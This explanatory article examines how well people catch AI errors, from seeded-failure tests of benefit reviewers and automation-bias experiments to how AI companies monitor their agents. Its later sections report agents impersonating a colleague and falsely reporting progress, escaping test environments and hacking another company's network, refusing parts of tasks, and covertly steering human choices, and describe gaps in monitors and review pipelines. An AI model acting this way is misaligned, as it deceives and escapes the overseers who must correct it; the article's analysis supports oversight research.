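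Reviewers may also suspect that a claim is a test and read it with extra care. The office can use the controls to check for this. Because 2% of ordinary recommendations are wrong, reviewers should object to ordinary claims slightly more often than to controls. If they object to 5% of the controls but only 1% of ordinary claims, something about the planted files is probably making them suspicious. The office can also ask reviewers to report any claim they think is a test, before they learn whether they are right.

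Reviewers who know that tests exist may be more careful in general. This is fine if the office plants a few claims every month, because the extra care is then part of normal work. But if it tests for only one announced month a year, the score may not apply to the other eleven.

### Is it fair to deceive reviewers?

Planting false claims means misleading staff about the files they review. Some may feel that their employer is trying to trap them, and a reviewer who has spent twenty minutes worrying about an invented claimant's illness has good reason to complain. The practice is common enough that the ICO lists a form of "mystery shopping" among the options organisations could consider. Testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI.

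The office can limit the deception by telling everyone in advance that it plants claims, why it does so, and who will see the results, while keeping the timing and the cases secret. It should discuss the plan with staff representatives and avoid needlessly distressing stories in the planted claims. The reason to keep individual claims secret is that people check more carefully when they know they are being tested, as the laboratories did with declared samples compared with blind ones. Claimants also have an interest in knowing whether reviewers protect them during routine work.

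Reviewers who agreed to a test of the process have not agreed to a secret test of their fitness for the job, so the office should decide before the test starts whether individual scores can affect pay or discipline.

### Who gets the blame for a low score?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. Gaube and colleagues cite her work when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations.

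A seeded test could make this worse, because it gives each reviewer a score. A manager might blame the problem on one careless employee, the reviewer who caught 1 of 12 seeds. But even if all five reviewers had the same 36.7% chance of catching any seed, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of them would catch no more than 1 of 12. The best of the five caught only 7, so replacing the worst would leave most of the problem in place.

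The EDPS says failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", and recommends looking for root causes, which the office can do with the 38 misses. The cause is staffing if reviewers rarely had time to open the scan, or the screen if they opened the right record and it showed a zero with no label. An individual may need help if they repeatedly do much worse than colleagues with the same kind of claims, the same screen and the same amount of time. Even then, the office should repeat the test before acting, and begin with training.

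Managers can also misuse a high score. A company that needs evidence for a regulator could plant blatant faults, report 59 catches out of 59, and leave out how easy the faults were to spot. Someone independent of the team that runs the review should therefore choose or approve the seeds, and the report should include examples of them, the false-alarm rate, and the results for each type of fault.

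Small organisations may find seeded-failure testing too expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, acknowledge that such testing takes time, money and expertise in studying people, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Checklists are much cheaper, but an organisation can satisfy one without its oversight being effective. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough answer. A small benefits office might test its reviewers with 14 well-made seeds of the failure that would harm claimants most. If reviewers missed ten of them, the office would know it had something to fix without running a larger test.

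## How often do reviewers catch AI errors in experiments, and what changes the rate?

Researchers have given doctors, programmers and other professionals AI output with known errors, much as the benefits office did with its 60 faulty claims. When the AI was wrong, participants still gave the right answer from about a fifth to about two thirds of the time. The rate depended on the participants, the task and what the researchers had told them about the AI.

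### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was a working AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but had edited its advice so that it was right on 9 of the first 10 sounds, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10.

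Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by rejecting its advice. They therefore caught 58% of its errors in that block and accepted the other 42%.

The sounds did not get harder during the session. Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise it. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the start. From the second block on, answers given after seeing the AI's advice were less accurate than these unaided first answers. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

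The problem in the first block was that participants rejected correct recommendations. They averaged 81%, but would have scored 90% by accepting everything. They must have rejected somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the AI's correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its single error. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight, that people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than people alone. Participants missed the first standard while the AI was reliable and the second after it became unreliable.

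Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without being prompted, that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported a decline when asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. An office should therefore not rely on reviewers to report that a software update has gone wrong, even if they reverse some of the resulting errors. Someone who can see the results of thousands of cases is better able to notice the problem.

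A drop in the system's accuracy from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is extreme. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from that of the wrong advice. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience.

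### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, alongside their usual reference sources. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. The researchers offered half of the physicians the model's unaltered recommendations and offered the other half a version with errors inserted into three of the six. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included training in how to evaluate its output critically.

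*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians' diagnostic reasoning scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with faulty advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The three assessors who scored the reasoning did not know which advice each physician had received. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis scored 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

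These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which the second group received sound advice. If the second group matched the first group's 90.5% on those three, it scored about 62% on the other three. Physicians who never consulted the model could not have been misled by it, so the score was probably even lower among those who read the faulty recommendations.

The trial compared faulty advice with sound advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better with no AI. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial also doesn't show what effect the course had, only that such a course is not enough to prevent the loss.

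### Programmers and plausible code

An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true whenever the program reaches it, for instance that an account balance is not negative. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement.

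If every mistake about a correct assertion was a false alarm, the programmers caught 49% of the faults and raised false alarms on 26% of the correct assertions. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, less than half the 1.3 that reviewers scored in the benefits office's seeded test. The programmers caught more faults than those reviewers, but largely because they objected more readily.

As in the study of silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the fault.

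### Does expertise protect people?

The best-known earlier experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

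| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists were right almost equally often. When it was wrong, the most experienced group gave more than twice as many right answers as the least experienced, but was still right less than half the time. An organisation that checked its staff only on cases the AI got right would therefore have seen little reason to prefer an experienced reviewer.

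Later studies have found less benefit from expertise. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference, though they had only 11 experienced physicians. Digital Health Insights describes a study by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI system misclassified invented patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors treated one patient after another and saw who recovered, so they had enough information to discover the error. They still accepted the classification, and did no better than members of the public had in an earlier version of the study.

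The results may differ because the experts could check different things. A very experienced radiologist can see from the image that a suggested category doesn't fit. In the study by Viñas and colleagues, a doctor could find the error only by comparing recovery rates across many patients. Similarly, an experienced benefits reviewer may spot an implausible income at once but be no better than a newcomer at noticing that the software has started refusing too many people from one town.

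### Are large errors easier to catch?

In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants could adjust an algorithm's recommendations before they took effect. They were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations than the others, and made smaller changes when they did. On average, their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

This may be because people can judge the size of an error only against their own estimate. An unusual case may mislead both the algorithm and the reviewer, so that a very wrong recommendation looks reasonable. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were better able to judge errors because they had their own information about how serious a report was.

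If an office's reviewers catch many errors of £10 but few of £5,000, the catch rate will make the review look more useful than it is. The office could also report the share of wrongly refused money that its reviewers restored.

### When nobody can say which decision was wrong

The largest of these experiments has no catch rate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

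About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI-assisted groups how their model treated gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic model that relying on its grades might lead them to discriminate.

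Participants followed the two models equally often. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary for the public, stresses this finding but does not mention how little weight participants gave either model. When the AI's overall grades favoured one applicant by two points, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them.

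Even this weak influence changed who was selected. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. Participants who mostly ignored the AI still passed on its discrimination, because small shifts in many choices went in the same direction.

Either applicant in a pair could be a defensible choice, so the researchers could detect the discrimination only by comparing groups of participants who saw different models. An organisation could run a similar test by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases and comparing outcomes for men and women.

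### Why there is no single catch rate

It is tempting to average these results and conclude that people catch about half of AI errors. But the experiments did not measure the same thing, as a comparison of what participants had to do makes clear:

| Experiment | What counted as a correct answer | Right by guessing | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | "Normal" or "abnormal" | 50% | 58% |
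| Assertions about code | "Correct" or "incorrect" | 50% | 49% |
| Mammograms | One of several categories | Under 50% | 20–46% |
| Written clinical cases | The right diagnosis | Close to 0% | About 62% (estimated) |
| Silent defects in code | A repaired program | Close to 0% | 39% |

By this measure, the programmers who judged assertions scored 49%, about the same as the 50% expected from random guessing. Those who had to find silent defects scored 39%, but they could not have repaired a program by guessing.

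Subtracting the guesses does not solve the problem, because nobody knows what people do when they are unsure. The 58% for heart sounds could mean that participants recognised a sixth of the errors and flipped a coin for the rest, or that they recognised 58% and followed the AI on the rest. The mammogram figures, by contrast, can undercount the errors that radiologists noticed, because a radiologist who rejected the AI's suggested category but chose another wrong one counted as wrong.

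The share of wrong outputs also differed, from 30% in the second part of the mammogram study to 50% in the faulty-advice group of the ChatGPT trial and 100% in the last block of heart sounds. In the benefits office it is 2%. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so these experiments probably overstate the share of errors the same people would catch in ordinary work.

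Other laboratory conditions have a similar effect. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had 12.5 minutes per case, three times as long as the office's reviewers have per claim. Some researchers also make participants unusually suspicious. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users who judged an AI's data analysis, explicitly encouraged them to distrust the AI and rewarded them for it, which few employers do.

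But some laboratory conditions make people do worse than they would at work. Participants in the heart-sound study were told the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on only half of the sounds they heard, so they reasonably trusted it too much. They also could not examine the patient, look up vital signs or ask a colleague, and no patient would suffer if they were wrong. In an earlier comparison, radiologists read mammograms more accurately in the clinic than in a laboratory.

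Some of these influences raise the rate and others lower it, by unknown amounts, so an office cannot adjust a published rate to fit its own circumstances. Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful to it, because both groups did the same task under the same conditions and differed only in the help they received.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people give too much weight to a recommendation they see first, one remedy is to make them decide before they see it. Several studies support this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose a healthier ingredient for a meal. They tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The designs made people decide before seeing the answer, wait for it, or ask for it. As a group, they reduced over-reliance more than explanations did,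 although participants liked them less.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge invented defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before making their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, similarly reports that experienced clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, particularly when it came with an explanation.

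The heart-sound study is the main evidence against this remedy. Schlicker and colleagues expected people who classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer to be better at rejecting wrong advice. Over the whole session, they did about as well as people who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, when the advice was always wrong, those who classified first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

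That does not establish that judging first is harmful, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The pattern of differences across the four blocks was statistically significant, but for the last block alone, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better with judging first. The safest conclusion is that judging first did not produce the benefit the researchers expected.

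The studies also used different comparison groups. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing designs with AI advice that came with explanations, which may themselves increase reliance on the AI. In the heart-sound study, the comparison group saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal". Reviewers who judge first can therefore look better than people misled by an explanation, but no better than people who saw only a one-word answer.

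The rate probably also depends on what reviewers can do when they disagree with the AI. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay the recording, but they had no other evidence to settle a disagreement. On average they were only "somewhat confident" in their classifications, and many gave way to a system they believed to be 96% accurate. A benefits reviewer who has decided "pay" and then sees that the AI decided "refuse" can open the original scan and check which answer is right. Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer may work better where a disagreement leads to a further check, but none of these experiments tested that.

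The benefits office has too few staff for reviewers to read every file and make a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. It could instead hide the recommendation in a random tenth of cases until the reviewer has made a first decision, then record both that decision and the final one. Even if this did not improve the review, it would show how often reviewers abandon a correct decision after seeing a wrong recommendation, which an ordinary approval log cannot show.

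### Explanations

In the experiment on assertions, explanations in ordinary language brought no overall benefit, although many designers hope that explanations will help people catch more of an AI's errors. Poor explanations may have done harm, since programmers who saw them were less accurate and more confident. Their odds of judging correctly were 0.58 times what they would otherwise have been. If their accuracy were 60% without a poor explanation, it would be about 47% with one.

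An explanation of a wrong answer usually comes from the same system that made the mistake. If the benefits software has lost the specialist's letter, it may explain a refusal by writing that "the file contains no specialist evidence", which is accurate and makes the refusal sound more reasonable.

People seem to find errors more easily when the AI breaks its work into steps they can check. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* cites studies in which people diagnosed errors more easily after software had split a calculation into separate spreadsheet columns or displayed it as a diagram. In the benefits office, that would mean showing the income figure the AI used, its date and the document it came from, instead of a paragraph about why the claimant does not qualify. The reviewer could then see that the AI had relied on a salary from eighteen months ago, which a fluent paragraph based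 on that salary would not show.

### Warnings and labels

The best result for a remedy comes from a trial similar to the one in Pakistan. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

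That is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to faulty advice in the earlier trial, though the trials used different models and different people. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure added anything to the effect of the traffic light.

The errors in this experiment may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to flag, because the researchers had inserted them. The light's rating was the average of ratings from three other language models, which would not be particularly likely to agree with an error that a person made up. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar data may well make the same one, and the light would then be green. A physician who has learned to rely on the light might be less likely to catch that error than one who never had the light.

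General warnings seem to do less. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals warned that their generic model might lead them to discriminate followed it as much as others followed the fair model. No group used the generic model without a warning, so the warning may have had an effect that this comparison could not detect. But the warning was hard to act on, because it did not identify which of the 12 choices to reconsider.

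Labeling code as AI-generated can make reviewers look at it longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some sections carried a label saying that an AI tool had generated them. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a section when it had the label. They did not scan it more closely, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. The researchers had put faults in the code but did not score whether participants found them, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

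A warning about missing data has an advantage over all of these because it identifies what is wrong with a particular case. None of these experiments tested such a warning, but the heart-sound study gives some indication of what happens without one. In its last block, the sound and picture came from different recordings, an input fault that an attentive participant could in principle have noticed. Participants still accepted 42% of the wrong recommendations. An on-screen message reading "sound and image do not match" might have helped. Researchers could test this by showing the message to a random half of participants.

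### Practice on failures

The failure training that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested made people check more thoroughly, but nobody knows how many more errors it would help them catch. The newer trials can't be used to estimate this. The physicians in Pakistan had learned about AI's weaknesses in a course rather than by accepting a wrong answer and then discovering the mistake.

To learn from practice, reviewers also need feedback they can use. In the study by Viñas and colleagues, doctors saw the outcome for every patient but did not learn that the AI was wrong, because that required comparing patterns across patients. A benefits reviewer would learn much more easily from being told "you approved this claim, and page 4 was missing." An office that runs a seeded test already has the material for such training. To measure the effect, it could give a random half of its reviewers the feedback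 a month before the others and add new seeded cases in between.

### Fewer cases per reviewer

The evidence that time pressure does harm is better than the evidence on how much a smaller caseload would help. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave people a few more seconds per case, not minutes.

An office's own logs may overstate how much giving reviewers more time would help. In the invented test that combined time with planted faults, reviewers caught 1 of the 35 faults on which they spent less than the minimum credible time, and 35 of the other 65. If more time had made the quick reviews as good as the slow ones, the overall catch rate would have risen from 36% to 54%. But reviewers may have spent longer on some claims because they had already noticed something odd, in which case giving everyone more time would raise the rate by less.

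To find out, the office would have to reduce the caseload for randomly chosen reviewers or weeks and compare catch rates. It would need nearly 120 seeds in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 54%, and more if results from the same reviewer resemble each other.

### An independent second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 36.7% of detectable failures, as in the office's seeded test, two might seem likely to catch 60% between them:

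1 − (1 − 0.367)² ≈ 0.60

Like the capture–recapture estimate, this wrongly assumes that the two reviewers do not find the same failures hard. Applying the formula to each type of failure separately gives a lower total:

| Type of failure | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing page | 60% | 84% |
| Stale data | 35% | 58% |
| Silent default | 15% | 28% |
| Average | 36.7% | 56.5% |

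The real gain would probably be smaller still. Some failures of each type are harder to catch than others, and both reviewers would see the same wrong recommendation, which could lead them to the same mistake. People may also take less care when they know somebody else is checking. In Skitka's experiment, students who shared the monitoring with a partner made as many errors as those who worked alone. To be independent, the second reviewer should see neither the first reviewer's decision nor the AI's recommendation.

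Even at a 56.5% catch rate, a second review takes a lot of time. Out of 150 detectable failures a month, the pair would catch about 85, compared with 55 for one reviewer. Deciding all 10,000 claims a second time would take more than 800 hours at the experts' pace, or about 27 hours for each extra failure caught. If either reviewer could object, and their false alarms were independent, they would challenge about 955 correct recommendations a month, up from about 490 with one reviewer.

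The office could get most of that benefit by changing its software to label every default value. If reviewers then noticed silent defaults as often as they notice missing pages, they would catch about 22 more failures a month without reading any file twice. It is a guess that labels would raise the rate from 15% to 60%, but another round of seeds would be enough to check.

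## Are the people who oversee AI agents tested?

The benefits office's reviewers judge one finished recommendation at a time. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages, before anyone sees a result. People oversee an agent mainly by approving individual steps as it works or by reading records of its work that monitoring software has flagged. They often read only a summary that another AI system wrote.

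A reviewer who sees only part of an agent's work may miss a failure because that part looks fine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only one of those turns would have found it reasonable.

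Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate. They suggest that a person who read the whole record could often find evidence of the error.

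### How often users approve an agent's requests

Coding agents can be set to stop and ask before a risky step. OpenAI's documentation for its agent Codex lists steps that need approval, including blocked network requests and edits to files outside the permitted folders.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of such requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these figures, like the override rates from Poland and Spain, can't show how many harmful ones users approved. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans come up far less often than requests to run a command, and they are easier to compare with what the user wanted.

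The 97% also leaves out requests that never appeared. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous requests in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that can block an agent's action, stopped 937 of them (89%).

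Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during a long monitoring task, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous commands. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

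Anthropic published the study to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so a developer protecting a real project might do much better than 13.6%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers.

### When people and software check the same commands

Anthropic reports that the automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

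| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one command in ten got past both the software check and the testers. Testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that the software missed (95% interval 2% to 11%), well below their overall catch rate of 13.6%. Those commands were apparently harder for people to catch too. A company that assumed its staff would catch 13.6% of what the software missed would therefore overestimate them.

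The result also depends on who can stop an action. If either the software or the person could block a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (90%). If the software only passed suspicious commands to a person for a decision, and people judged them as these testers did, they would have stopped 137 (13%). A warning would probably make people look harder, so the second figure should be higher in practice, but the study did not test this.

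### How much of the agents' work do people read?

AI companies also use agents internally, including to develop new AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* in November 2026 to warn policymakers about this. "Handoff" is their term for the gradual delegation of AI research to agents, until no person directs, reviews or authorises it.

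From the companies' own reports, they derive that less than 0.01% of internal agent activity reaches a person for safety review. For OpenAI, they put the share of internal coding records that software passed to people at between 0.001% and 0.01%. For Anthropic, they start from the flags. Its software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 a week. So

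total transcripts = 100,000 ÷ 0.002 to 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 50 to 100 million a week

share reviewed = 50 ÷ 100 million to 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.00005% to 0.0001%

That is between one transcript in two million and one in a million.

The calculation assumes that all the figures describe the same system at the same time, but they come from two Anthropic documents with different dates, and the flag rate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which may have changed the number of flags. The figure of 50 has some outside support, since rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August risk report, gives the same number. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, people would be reading only about 0.01% of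 the transcripts.

A tiny share may be enough. Most agent activity is presumably harmless, and the 50 transcripts are those left after software has filtered the flags, so they should be much more suspicious than a random 50. The calculation also leaves out the agent work that engineers read as part of their jobs.

The share does show how much depends on the filter. For every 2,000 flagged transcripts, one reaches a person. If the software discards the transcript that contains a real failure, the best reviewer in the company can't catch it. The people who do get a transcript also rely on AI-written summaries of it, which could leave out the one line that matters, as a summary of a claim file can hide a missing page. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". (In recursive summarisation,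 an AI system summarises parts of a long record and then summarises the summaries.)

### Why companies let AI check first

The companies' main argument is the volume of work that agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues mention a mathematics project in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that even in ordinary engineering, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

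*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a presentation of the same work, Trębacz (2025) reported that an AI model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Those reactions are weaker evidence than a catch rate, because developers can like a reviewer that misses a lot. OpenAI has since extended AI review from code to agents' actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies actions that would otherwise need the user's approval.

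The other argument is that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue", and its planted commands are the best evidence for it. Among real sessions that the company's safety software had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

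The automatic check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Employees had refused those actions at the time or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic said that for someone who already checks every action carefully, switching to the automatic check was "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

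### Testing the monitors and the people together

If software decides what human reviewers see, their catch rate covers only the failures the software forwards. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the reviewers.

Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors forward 50 of them, and its reviewers catch 80% of those, or 40. A report that gave only the reviewers' 80% would make the oversight look good, although 60 of the 100 flaws got through. A second company has weaker reviewers but better monitors:

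| | Flaws forwarded | Caught by people | Reviewers' catch rate | End-to-end catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 50 of 100 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| Second company | 90 of 100 | 54 | 60% | 54% |

The second company stops more flaws even though its reviewers do worse. Its monitors may also be forwarding harder cases, so its reviewers might be just as good. Perfect reviewers at the first company would raise the total only from 40 to 50, so it should improve its monitors first.

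The company cannot tell from the combined figure which part failed, so it also needs to know how many flaws the monitors forwarded and what information about them the summaries contained.

Such a test would take months at the volumes Anthropic reports. If reviewers read 50 transcripts a week and no more than a tenth were planted, testers could include five flawed transcripts a week and would need 12 weeks to include 60. If the monitors forwarded only half of the flawed transcripts, testers would have to plant 120 for reviewers to see 60.

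Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the people who review the monitors' output at AI companies. They report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's study of planted commands comes closest, but its subjects were paid testers approving single steps, not staff reading flagged transcripts.

The companies have tested their monitors more thoroughly than their reviewers. Apollo planted failures in records of real coding work to test automatic checks at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says its check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it made changes in response. Apollo would presumably get more work if governments required such tests, but the gap it points out also appears in the company statements it quotes.

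Pistillo and colleagues want a similar test for the largest decisions, such as whether to release a new model. Companies would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many are overridden by the people responsible for the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. They do not say how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so the 86% doesn't show how much the agent influenced them.

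### From action to repair

The second measure Pistillo and colleagues propose is the total time from an agent's action to the repair, because the agent can keep acting while its record waits for review. This total has three parts: the time from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the repair.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had contacted an outside chatbot during a training run. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The agent therefore kept running for up to 2 hours 48 minutes after the contact. About nine tenths of that time came after the review began, so reporting only the 18 minutes it took to start the review would have made OpenAI's response seem excellent.

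After an earlier incident, OpenAI said it was putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning so that it could intervene more quickly. Faster monitoring shortens the wait for a flag, which in this case was at most 15 minutes. To shorten the 2.5 hours that followed, the company would need to know what happened during them. The reviewer may have needed the time to understand the record, or may have understood it immediately and then had to find someone with the authority to stop the run.

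Other delays are much longer. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying its reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript. A news item on Webull about an Anthropic report describes agents that refused parts of a task, which no one noticed until a manual review three days later.

An average delay can also look good because it leaves out failures that nobody found. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff cleaned up an affected system after spotting agents that had escaped their test environment. Two days later the agents escaped again, undetected, and hacked into another AI company's network before staff shut them down. In a log of repair times, the first escape could have counted as a success, and the second would have had no entry until much later. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the tester knows when each one began and can report how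 many are still open after, for example, 24 hours.

Someone also has to be responsible for checking what AI agents do. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations, US Rep. Casar's office sent a letter asking who, "if anyone", had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. If nobody was, the logs could have gone unreviewed indefinitely.

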